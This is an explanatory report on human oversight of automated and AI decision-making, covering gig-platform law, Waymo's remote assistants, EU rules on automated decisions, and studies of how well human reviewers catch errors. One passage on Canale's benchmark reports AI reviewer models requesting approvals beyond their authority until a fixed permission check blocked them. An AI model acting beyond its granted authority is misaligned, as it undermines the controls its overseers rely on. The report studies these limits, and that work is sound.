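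Under the Directive's best-known provision, the law will presume that people are employees if a platform controls how they work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The Directive also requires platforms to tell workers about their automated systems and to have people make or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions.

An EU directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and the Czech draft gives a good idea of what this one means in practice. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, sets out its rules. Applied to the courier's shift, they work roughly as follows:

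- The software can still offer the saucepan, set the price and track the delivery.
- A human being has to take any decision to restrict or end the courier's contract or to cancel the account.
- The platform has to give written reasons for suspending the account or refusing to pay, even if the courier doesn't ask for them.
- The courier can ask for a review of any automated decision, and the platform has two weeks to respond.
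- If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform has two weeks to put it right or two months to pay compensation.

The platform must also appoint someone with the authority to override the software, and must assess the software's effects on workers at least every two years. Because the assessment doesn't depend on complaints, it could catch a pay formula that workers had wrongly accepted as fair.

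Written reasons will help only if couriers can use them. Scimex's *AI bosses are creating a new problem for gig workers* (2026) describes research on two kinds of explanation. A local explanation gives the details of the case, such as how late a delivery was. A counterfactual explanation tells the courier what would have changed the result, for example that arriving ten minutes earlier would have avoided the fine. Miles Yang of Macquarie Business School, who worked on the study, told Information Age that counterfactual explanations are very effective if platforms keep them simple. Giving both kinds at once can overwhelm couriers reading them between deliveries.

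Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. It is too early to say reliably how many did, but many were running late. Szabová described progress as slow in August. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, found that several governments had not published a draft. Germany was still writing its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Even the Czech law was due to take effect only on 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline.

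In January 2026 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a delivery area run purely through an app cannot have its own works council. Employees elect these councils to represent them, and the councils have a say when an employer introduces technology to monitor staff. As Parekh and Bell explain, the court held that digital control does not replace the organisational leadership that the law requires. An app can therefore do much of a manager's work without riders there being entitled to the local council that a workplace with a human manager could have. The ruling came too late to influence the Directive, but it makes the demand for a human contact easier to understand.

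The Directive does not protect people managed by AI in an ordinary business. A café serves its customers in person, so a barista at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm would presumably have to rely on general rules about automated decisions if the café's AI agent, Mona, tried to dismiss them. De Micheli and colleagues point out that most EU workers lack equivalent safeguards. They favour a separate EU law on algorithmic management in all workplaces, which they expect to cost companies and governments less than amending several existing directives.

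### Consistency and cost

Defenders of algorithmic management usually argue that software is more consistent and cheaper than people. The OECD accepts that algorithmic management could make managers' decisions more consistent and objective. Software can apply the same rule to every courier, while a human dispatcher can give the best orders to a friend, or forgive one courier's lateness and punish another's.

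Software can apply a bad rule consistently. If the app ignores delays caused by shops, it will penalise every courier who has to wait for an order. Managers who use such software disagree about its effect on bias. American managers commonly told the OECD that it reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan more often reported no effect or an increase.

The cost of human review is a much stronger reason to automate order assignments than account closures. Suppose a platform has 10,000 couriers who each deliver 20 orders a day. No company could afford to have people approve 200,000 assignments daily. But if the platform considers closing 1% of the accounts each month, about three full-time reviewers could handle the 100 cases, even at five hours per case.

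A traditional company with 10,000 couriers would employ far more supervisors than these three reviewers. If the platform gave every 50 couriers a human manager who checked in with them daily, it would need 200 managers. A law that requires a human decision only when somebody may lose their account therefore brings back very few supervisory jobs, and the platform would need even fewer reviewers if it allowed five minutes for each case instead of five hours.

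## Driverless taxis and their remote staff

A delivery platform can run with few supervisors, but it still needs couriers. Driverless taxi companies have automated the implementer's work too. Their cars make safety-critical decisions all day with nobody at the wheel, and a small remote staff helps when a car's software can't determine what to do.

Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, is the largest of these companies in the US. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators of self-driving vehicles how their remote staff work. In its reply, Waymo reported more than 3,000 cars in six cities, over 400,000 paid trips a week, and 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 by October.

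### When the car asks for help

The car does all the real-time driving, including steering, braking and avoiding collisions. It contacts a remote assistant when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help. The assistant may be asked to check whether the last passenger left the car clean, or to suggest a path around an obstacle. The answer usually arrives within seconds, and the assistant then returns to a shared pool to wait for the next car. The car can delay or reject the advice, for example if a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of these requests before an assistant answers.

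Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that no assistant monitors a particular car. An assistant gets involved only if the car detects a possible problem. Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. A car that mistakes a closed ramp for an open one presumably does not request help.

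Remote assistants can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

In remote driving, a person controls the car's steering and speed over a network, so delays matter much more than in remote guidance. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and an assistant in the Philippines, and a car going 30 miles an hour covers more than three metres in that time. Waymo does not use remote driving. It has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at two miles an hour, but as of February it had used this only in training. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to ten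 miles an hour. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows its remote staff only to give advice, and Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares them to the dispatchers who advise human truckers.

Waymo also says that some Chinese companies use remote driving, but it doesn't name them or say how many cars each of their operators handles. Remote driving needs far more staff than remote advice, because a person can drive only one car at a time but can advise dozens in turn.

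### How many cars one person can help

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. That is one for every 43 cars in the fleet, but some of those cars are always parked or charging. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week. If they averaged 15 miles an hour, including stops, about 1,600 were on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant.

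To keep 70 assistants on duty day and night, Waymo needs far more than the 70 that some news reports say it employs. With 40-hour weeks, it would take nearly 300.

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars request help, so the rate is unknown. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said only that requests per mile had fallen over time. In a footnote to its original request for information, Markey's office mentions a former Waymo operator who reportedly had to intervene around 30 times a day. That account dates from 2021, and a rate per car can't be calculated from it without knowing how many cars the operator was covering.

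In an invented example, each car needs help once every five hours, and each request takes a person three minutes. A car then takes up three of every 300 minutes, or 1% of one person's time, so one person could supervise at most 100 cars.

The result depends heavily on how long the help takes. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, cites robotics researcher Missy Cummings's estimate that the delays recorded by city services take about 20 minutes each to resolve. These are probably the harder cases, and a remote assistant may not be busy for the whole 20 minutes. But if every request took 20 minutes of an assistant's time, the ceiling would fall from 100 cars to 15.

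Even in the three-minute case, 100 cars would be too many, because requests arrive irregularly and the person would have no spare time to clear a queue. If requests come at random and vary in length, a person with 50 cars is free about half the time, and a car waits about three minutes for help on average. With 80 cars, the average wait is roughly ten minutes.

Pooling the staff greatly shortens waits. If ten people share 800 cars, each still has 80 cars' worth of work, but the average wait falls to about half a minute. This is because a waiting car can go to whoever finishes first, and with ten people at work somebody finishes about every 18 seconds. This is a good reason for Waymo to use a shared pool rather than give each assistant a fixed group of cars.

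### When many cars ask at once

Pooling assistants works well only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose a company has 600 cars and six assistants, and a power cut leaves a third of the cars needing help at once. Those 200 requests take 600 minutes of work in total, so the last car waits 100 minutes. To handle every request within six minutes, the company would need 100 assistants, or one for every six cars.

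On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. This usually worked, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

In a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal, the assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

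The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Ordinary traffic jams caused some of the stops. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

Waymo says its assistants give advice, but at these junctions the cars waited for an answer before moving, so in practice the assistants were giving approval. Approval is safe when an answer comes quickly, but here the wait became a hazard. San Francisco's county transport authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded, and one city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

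Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to move them in a particular order. An assistant who deals with each car as a separate request could miss this, so the number of assistants was only part of the problem.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a management failure rather than a software fault, since Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started.

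Hiring enough assistants for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, and most of them would usually have little to do. Waymo has instead tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. A check is worth keeping only if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the delays it causes. Waymo also told the city that it had improved its staffing for emergencies, but could not say how many people it had added.

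Waymo can also take cars off the road. When a storm approached the Bay Area in November 2026, it reduced its fleet and then paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One of its cars still blocked a flooded junction. Fewer cars need fewer assistants, but passengers have to find another way to travel, and a taxi with a human driver might have kept running.

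### The other people who keep the cars running

Remote assistants are a small part of the staff who support Waymo's fleet. The company's letters and filings describe many other jobs:

- A specialist team in the US deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.
- Rider support staff contact passengers when a trip is interrupted.
- Roadside crews fetch cars that cannot continue. They or tow trucks did this about 60 times during the power cut.
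- Depot workers clean the cars, while mechanics repair them and electricians maintain the chargers.
- Professional drivers test the technology on the road.
- Incident managers coordinate the response to emergencies, with more than 100 specialists on call.
- Other staff audit the remote assistants' work and review crashes.

People also decide where the cars may go. In November 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the US after a ban in California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The ban applied only in California, so stopping in Phoenix, Miami and Austin was Waymo's own strategic decision.

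Waymo says it brings hundreds of job opportunities to the cities it serves, but its letter gives no total for the staff who support the cars, so the labour saving is hard to calculate. If a human driver completes two trips an hour, 400,000 trips a week would require 5,000 full-time drivers. Comparing that figure with 300 remote assistants would exaggerate the saving, because a ride-hailing driver also cleans, refuels and looks after the car, and Waymo has to pay other people to do this.

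Some drivers may move into the new jobs. Aurora has retrained some of the commercially licensed drivers from its test vehicles as remote assistants. They have gone from implementing to supervising, though Aurora doesn't say how many.

### What has happened to drivers

There is little evidence on how driverless taxis affect drivers' employment. At a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, union representatives said that driverless cars were replacing human drivers and threatening their livelihoods. One of them spoke on behalf of 800,000 drivers, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The representatives had a clear interest in the matter, and their testimony did not include figures on lost jobs or earnings.

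Waymo's share of the work still seems too small to have displaced many drivers across California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026. Even if all of these rides had otherwise gone to the 800,000 drivers, each would have lost only about two that month. The effect must be much larger where Waymo's cars are concentrated, such as in San Francisco. But some passengers would not have taken a taxi at all without Waymo.

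A drop in demand might not show up as job losses at first. Ride-hailing drivers would probably spend longer waiting without pay between passengers, so their income could fall while a city's count of registered drivers stayed the same. Some would probably quit eventually. The pressure on drivers will grow quickly if Waymo reaches its reported target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

### What regulators require of remote staff

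The US has no federal standards for remote assistants. As of February 2026, Florida was the only state that required them to work in the country. Of the seven companies Senator Markey questioned, only Waymo used staff abroad. Its assistants in the Philippines need a local driving licence rather than an American one, but Waymo trains them in the road rules where its cars drive.

California adopted more detailed rules in April 2026, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main requirements. Remote staff must meet licensing and training standards. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The department can also order a company to reduce its fleet, which would help if the company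 had too few assistants to support all its cars.

The 30-second rule has applied since July and indirectly forces companies to keep enough people to answer the phones, but it doesn't guarantee that a waiting car gets help as quickly. Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports.

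California's new reporting rules could also miss long queues for help. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must report a car as immobilised if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes, then drives on after remote staff respond, does not count. Under this definition, more than 96% of the long stops during the power cut would have gone unreported to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The Public Utilities Commission's separate measure includes them because it counts stops of two minutes or more.

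A bill introduced by the California state senator Dave Cortese would originally have required one human for every three vehicles and a trained worker able to reach a car within ten minutes, according to Awesome Capital (2026). At that ratio, Waymo's whole fleet in February would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. Maintaining that staffing around the clock would take about 4,200 employees, nearly as many as the 5,000 drivers who could have provided the same trips.

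## Laws that require a human decision-maker, and whether human review works

The California bill would have set the number of people a robotaxi company must have on duty. European laws on automated decisions instead require a person to make certain decisions, or to be able to change them, and let companies work out how many people this takes. The Platform Work Directive does this for decisions to close couriers' accounts, and broader laws do it for loans, job applications and many other decisions.

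Suppose a customer in Germany asks a bank for a €15,000 loan. A credit agency gives the customer a low score based on their payment history. The bank's software recommends a refusal, and a loan officer clicks a button to confirm it. The customer's rights depend partly on whether the officer's click counts as a human decision.

### When a signature counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The main exceptions, according to the National Law Review, are that the person consents or that the decision is necessary for a contract. A bank that relies on either exception to refuse a customer must still let them ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the refusal.

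The bank could try to avoid all this by saying that its loan officer made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after consulting SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision.

The court disagreed, holding that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, and that treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in the customer's protection. The agency could have said that it decided nothing, while the bank could have said that a human had made the decision.

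In effect, the court looked at who really made the decision rather than who formally had the right to make it. It did not specify how strongly a lender has to rely on the score. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and has to consider all the relevant data. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions to close several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, but the court found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic.

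The table applies these rules to the kitchen loan.

| What the loan officer does | EU | UK since its 2025 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the software refuses the loan alone | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Usually allowed, with safeguards |
| Confirms every low score within seconds | Probably treated as automated | Probably treated as automated, so usually allowed with safeguards |
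| Reads the file and sometimes lends despite a low score | Probably a human decision | Probably a human decision |

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed the default for most decisions. A company may now let software decide alone if it tells the person about the decision, lets them respond, and gives them a way to contest the result and get a human to intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, so having an officer approve refusals without reviewing them would probably make no legal difference. British banks also have less reason to employ such an officer, since they can lawfully let software refuse most loans.

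The European Commission proposed a similar change, which would turn Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could make the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could then become the default in employment and credit. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early draft of the member states' compromise dropped the change. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the member states have since agreed their negotiating position on the wider package. The package is not yet law, and the ban remains in force.

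A German bank can comply with the ban by giving its officers enough time and discretion to make real decisions, or by dropping the officers and relying on one of the exceptions. So a court that refuses to count token signatures as human decisions doesn't necessarily protect the officers' jobs.

### The power to overrule the software

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the loan officer would have to be able to understand the software's limits, interpret the score, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The developer also has to help the officer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely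 too much on a machine's recommendations.

Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The officer does not have to approve each refusal, and for many systems monitoring could be enough. But for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities.

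These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. It also describes a transitional rule that could matter more than the delay, under which the duties apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank installs its scoring software in November 2027 and does not change the design, it could avoid Article 14 for years, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

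Another weakness is that Article 14 places most of the responsibility for automation bias on the developer. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A bank that gives its officers two minutes per application and a daily target will get hasty approvals, however clear the software's warnings are.

### What managers caught, and whom they blamed

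All these rules assume that a person who reviews a machine's work will notice when it is wrong. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) from Boston University and BCG tested this with managers in human resources and finance. They surveyed 1,261 managers, 813 of whom completed the experiment and passed an attention check.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers got budgets and the others got job descriptions. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but the researchers told managers at random that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

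Across all 813 managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The effects reported in the news come from the 23% of managers who had said in the survey that their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The table shows approximate results for this subgroup.

| Outcome | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
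| Accuracy of the review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when this could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they took themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share they gave to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their objections that were correct. The fall from 0.44 to 0.37 is the 16% drop that most accounts of the study quote. Managers who thought they were supervising an AI employee checked its work less well, took less responsibility for it, and more often wanted someone else to check it too. Wiles told HRD, a human resources magazine, that these managers were "kicking it down the road". In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares calling an AI an employee to naming a spreadsheet Steve, whose user might then start to believe that Steve made the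 mistakes.

If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, it had only about 190 members, or a little over 60 per label. Companies also chose whether to put agents on their charts, and those that did were more often large firms or in technology and finance. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern. Even so, the effect appeared in this subgroup and not in the whole sample, so it needs a second experiment before a company bases its policy on it.

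Several public accounts leave out the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when they thought the AI was an employee. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds that the label lowered trust in how the company would use AI by 10% and increased fear of replacement by 7%. In the March 2026 draft of the paper, these are correlations from the survey. Managers whose leaders already described AI as an employee or teammate trusted their organisation's plans less, perhaps with good reason. In the experiment, the label did not change how much managers worried about their jobs.

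A more worrying result for the laws is that managers who thought they were checking a tool's output, not an employee's, scored only 0.48 for accuracy over the whole sample. They were experienced and reviewed such documents in their jobs, although they had only 20 minutes to check five. When an additional review was free, 98% of them asked for one. The share fell to 45% when the researchers rewarded requests from managers who had missed most of the errors and penalised requests from those who had not. A bank that lets its officers pass on difficult refusals without penalty could therefore end up with two reviewers who each rely on the other.

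Other people may not accept that the AI is to blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) finds that people attribute more responsibility to a human who works with AI, and names lending as an area where employees could be blamed disproportionately. The loan officer may feel less responsible for the refusal while the customer holds the officer more responsible. This combination is a guess, because the two studies measured different people in different situations. A company could largely prevent it by stating in advance who is responsible for what.

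### When a human makes the result worse

The best-known summary of experiments on people working with AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), which analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a person working with an AI system did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, and there were signs of gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

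Whether people and an AI system did better together depended a lot on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were better than the AI system seem to have been better at judging when to trust it.

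A careful reviewer can make an accurate system less accurate. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loans and is wrong about 20 of them. An officer reviews all 1,000, corrects half of the wrong refusals and mistakenly overturns 3% of the correct ones. The officer has fixed ten errors and made 29 new ones. Whether the review was worthwhile depends on how the harm to the bank from 29 bad loans compares with the benefit to the ten applicants who had been wrongly refused.

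The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly used AI systems from before ChatGPT, but later studies have found the same difficulty with better models. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult diagnoses. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. But in a second trial by the same group, on how to treat patients after a diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it and about as well as the model alone. In the 2026 Kickstarter tournament, adding the best investor's ranking to the best model's made the forecast worse.

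If the pattern in the meta-analysis still holds, reviewers will more often lower accuracy as models outperform people at more tasks. But these studies measure average accuracy on familiar types of cases. A reviewer required by law is supposed to catch the unusual case, such as a customer whose low score comes from the debts of someone with the same name. A test with 30 cases might contain none like this, so its results could easily understate the reviewer's value.

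### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies. The argument has two steps:

1. People generally can't do what the policies ask of them. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and don't reliably notice when an algorithm is biased.
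2. Because the policies assume otherwise, they make it acceptable to use algorithms that would be too flawed to use alone. They also let the officials who bought an algorithm blame the employee who was supposed to supervise it.

Suppose the bank's software wrongly gives low scores to people who have recently moved to Germany. A regulator who asks about this might be satisfied to learn that a loan officer reviews every refusal. Without the officer, the bank would have had to fix the software or stop using it. On Green's argument, the customer would be better off at a bank with no reviewer and a strict regulator than at one with a reviewer who catches few errors.

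Green would instead require a government agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Private companies have no equivalent of this public review, but a financial regulator could ask a bank for the same evidence.

A natural objection is that the experiments tested people with little training, little time and no feedback, and that a company can change all three. From December 2027, the AI Act will require companies that use AI for purposes such as credit scoring to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

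A company can also measure how well its reviewers work. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of fictional weapons to the X-rays of real bags and recording which ones the screeners notice. The bank could similarly mix 50 refusals that it knows to be wrong into an officer's monthly files. If the officer confirms 990 of 1,000 ordinary refusals, the software may be very accurate or the officer may not be reading the files. The bank can tell which from the planted cases, because an officer who is reading the files would catch most of them, say 45, rather than five. The managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment took a test of this kind and, on average, did not do well.

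The reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it concedes much of Green's first step by accepting that nobody should trust a reviewer until a test has shown that the review works. The remaining disagreement is about what happens if the review fails the test. For Green, the bank would then have to justify the software without counting on the officer. The AI Act will require trained reviewers but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch, so a bank could comply and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

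The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so training human reviewers and giving them time may help less in future.

### The proposal to automate the reviewers

Some people draw the opposite conclusion and want AI to take over the reviewing. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) argues for this in the internal reviews that large companies do before they buy software, connect systems or release an application. If the kitchenware chain wanted to buy a booking system for its tents, specialists might check the supplier's finances, the contract, data protection, security and whether the system could recover from a crash. Each review is a "gate" that the project passes, fails or has to come back to with changes.

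Canale argues that a company needs these decisions and the records behind them, but doesn't necessarily need people to produce them. Software can replace a reviewer provided it has access to the facts that the policy depends on, its output meets the same standards as the reviewer's, and someone with the power to do so has authorised it to decide.

To test whether agents could do the work, Canale generated 300 fictional projects with five or six reviews each, 1,700 in total. Three inexpensive AI models carried out the reviews in September 2026. A review counted as fully correct only if the model reached the right decision (which could be a refusal), listed exactly the right problems and remedies, quoted its evidence accurately and stayed within its authority.

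| Reviewer | Right decision | Fully correct review | Projects with every review fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98% | 83% | 42% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 95% | 74% | 25% |
| Ordinary program with fixed rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All of Gemini's failures involved evidence, and many were trivial. In one, it quoted two correct values in the wrong order. Not counting such slips, 99% of its reviews and 95% of its projects were fully correct. The other two models each approved one project that should have failed. Luna, for example, passed a contract review although a data-processing agreement was missing. Gemini's whole run cost $72, or about four cents a review, which is less than any human specialist could charge.

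The models sometimes requested approvals they had no authority to give. In some cases, the rules let them approve a project on the condition that somebody fixed a problem later. Gemini requested this kind of approval 864 times, and a fixed permission check in the test environment blocked 466 of the requests because the rules did not allow them. Developers' firm limits on coding agents prevent unauthorised actions in a similar way.

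The bottom row of the table shows how much help the reviewers had. Canale gave the models the relevant facts as structured data and the company's policy as executable rules, so an ordinary program could get everything right. In a real company, somebody has to find those facts in emails, contracts and spreadsheets, which probably takes up much of a specialist's time. Canale describes two versions of a project that have the same 26 Word documents. They differ only in a separate data file that records whether anyone has properly checked the supplier, and this difference changes the right decision. A human or AI reviewer who sees only the documents can't get both versions right.

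No people took the test, so it can't show whether the models are better or worse than the specialists they might replace. The same rules were used to generate the cases and mark the answers, so a model that followed a bad policy perfectly would score 100%. Nobody measured how often an experienced reviewer would have noticed that the policy was bad.

### Counting the human work that remains

The more original part of Canale's paper is its method for counting human work. As in call centres, the cases left to people are usually the hard ones, so automating 80% of the reviews saves less than 80% of the labour. If the remaining 20% take twice as long as the average review, they account for 40% of the original hours. If they then take another 50% longer, perhaps because the specialist has to work out what the agent did, they account for 60%. That figure excludes the time people spend checking the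 other 80% of reviews.

Canale therefore adds up all the human hours, including time spent checking routine cases, correcting mistakes and maintaining the system, as well as the hours worked by outside suppliers. In one of the invented examples, 100 architecture reviews a month take 36 hours each, or 3,600 hours in all. Agents can handle 82 of them, and people spend 3.6 hours checking each of these. The other 18 are hard cases that used to take 72 hours each.

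- If the agents' preparation halves the time for hard cases, people work about 940 hours a month, a saving of 74%.
- If hard cases take as long as before and the system needs 120 hours of upkeep, people work about 1,710 hours, a saving of 52%.
- If hard cases take 50% longer, each routine check takes 12.6 hours, every review needs two hours of corrections and upkeep doubles to 240 hours, people work about 3,420 hours, a saving of only 5%.

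The agents handle 82% of the cases in all three versions. For a fictional department of 140 people with nine kinds of review, a similar calculation gives a staffing need of 44 to 169 people, so automation creates work in the worst version. Small volumes are especially unfavourable for automation because the upkeep is spread over few cases. In another example, five reviews a month take 120 hours without agents and 174 hours with them.

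Canale nevertheless predicts that by September 2033, companies will need at least 80% less human labour for the same reviews. Canale does not derive this figure from the benchmark, and even the paper's most favourable staffing scenario saves only 69%. Canale acknowledges this and states what would count against the prediction, which makes it more useful than most forecasts about AI and jobs. However, Canale has no data from a real company and has not measured any of the quantities in the calculation outside invented examples.

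The calculation also applies to the bank. Officers who confirm every refusal in a few seconds cost little but contribute little to the decisions. If the bank automates the routine cases and gives officers only the difficult ones, they will need more time per case than the old averages suggest. If it sets staffing by the share of cases automated, the remaining officers will have too little time, which leads to token review.

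### Review that improves decisions and review that assigns responsibility

Laws require human review both to catch mistakes and to make someone accountable for them. These aims are easy to confuse, but requiring someone to sign off on a decision can make them accountable for it without helping to catch mistakes.

AI systems can't be held accountable for their decisions. A company can't fine an agent or dock its pay, and Matthew Kropp of BCG, a researcher on the ALEX-3 experiment, told Rogelberg that "some human person has to be responsible". Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for whatever it does. Each agent would then formally have a supervisor, but one person could own many agents and might not have time to check them all.

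The law can also hold a company responsible when no human reviewed the decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on wrong information about fares from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Under the GDPR, a bank remains responsible for how it uses a customer's data, whether or not an officer approved the decision.

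This works only as long as the AI system has an identifiable owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that collects subscriptions, pays its own bills and keeps running after every record of its owner is lost. Fagan proposes that the law assign an AI system to its creator if the creator can be traced, and otherwise to the first person who takes control of it, with bounties if nobody wants to. Such businesses are still hypothetical. The closest examples, Andon Labs' shops, have a company that signs the lease.

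Making an individual employee answer for an AI system's mistakes is harder to justify. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A loan officer with two minutes per file is in that position, and so is a developer who has to sign off code that nobody had time to read.

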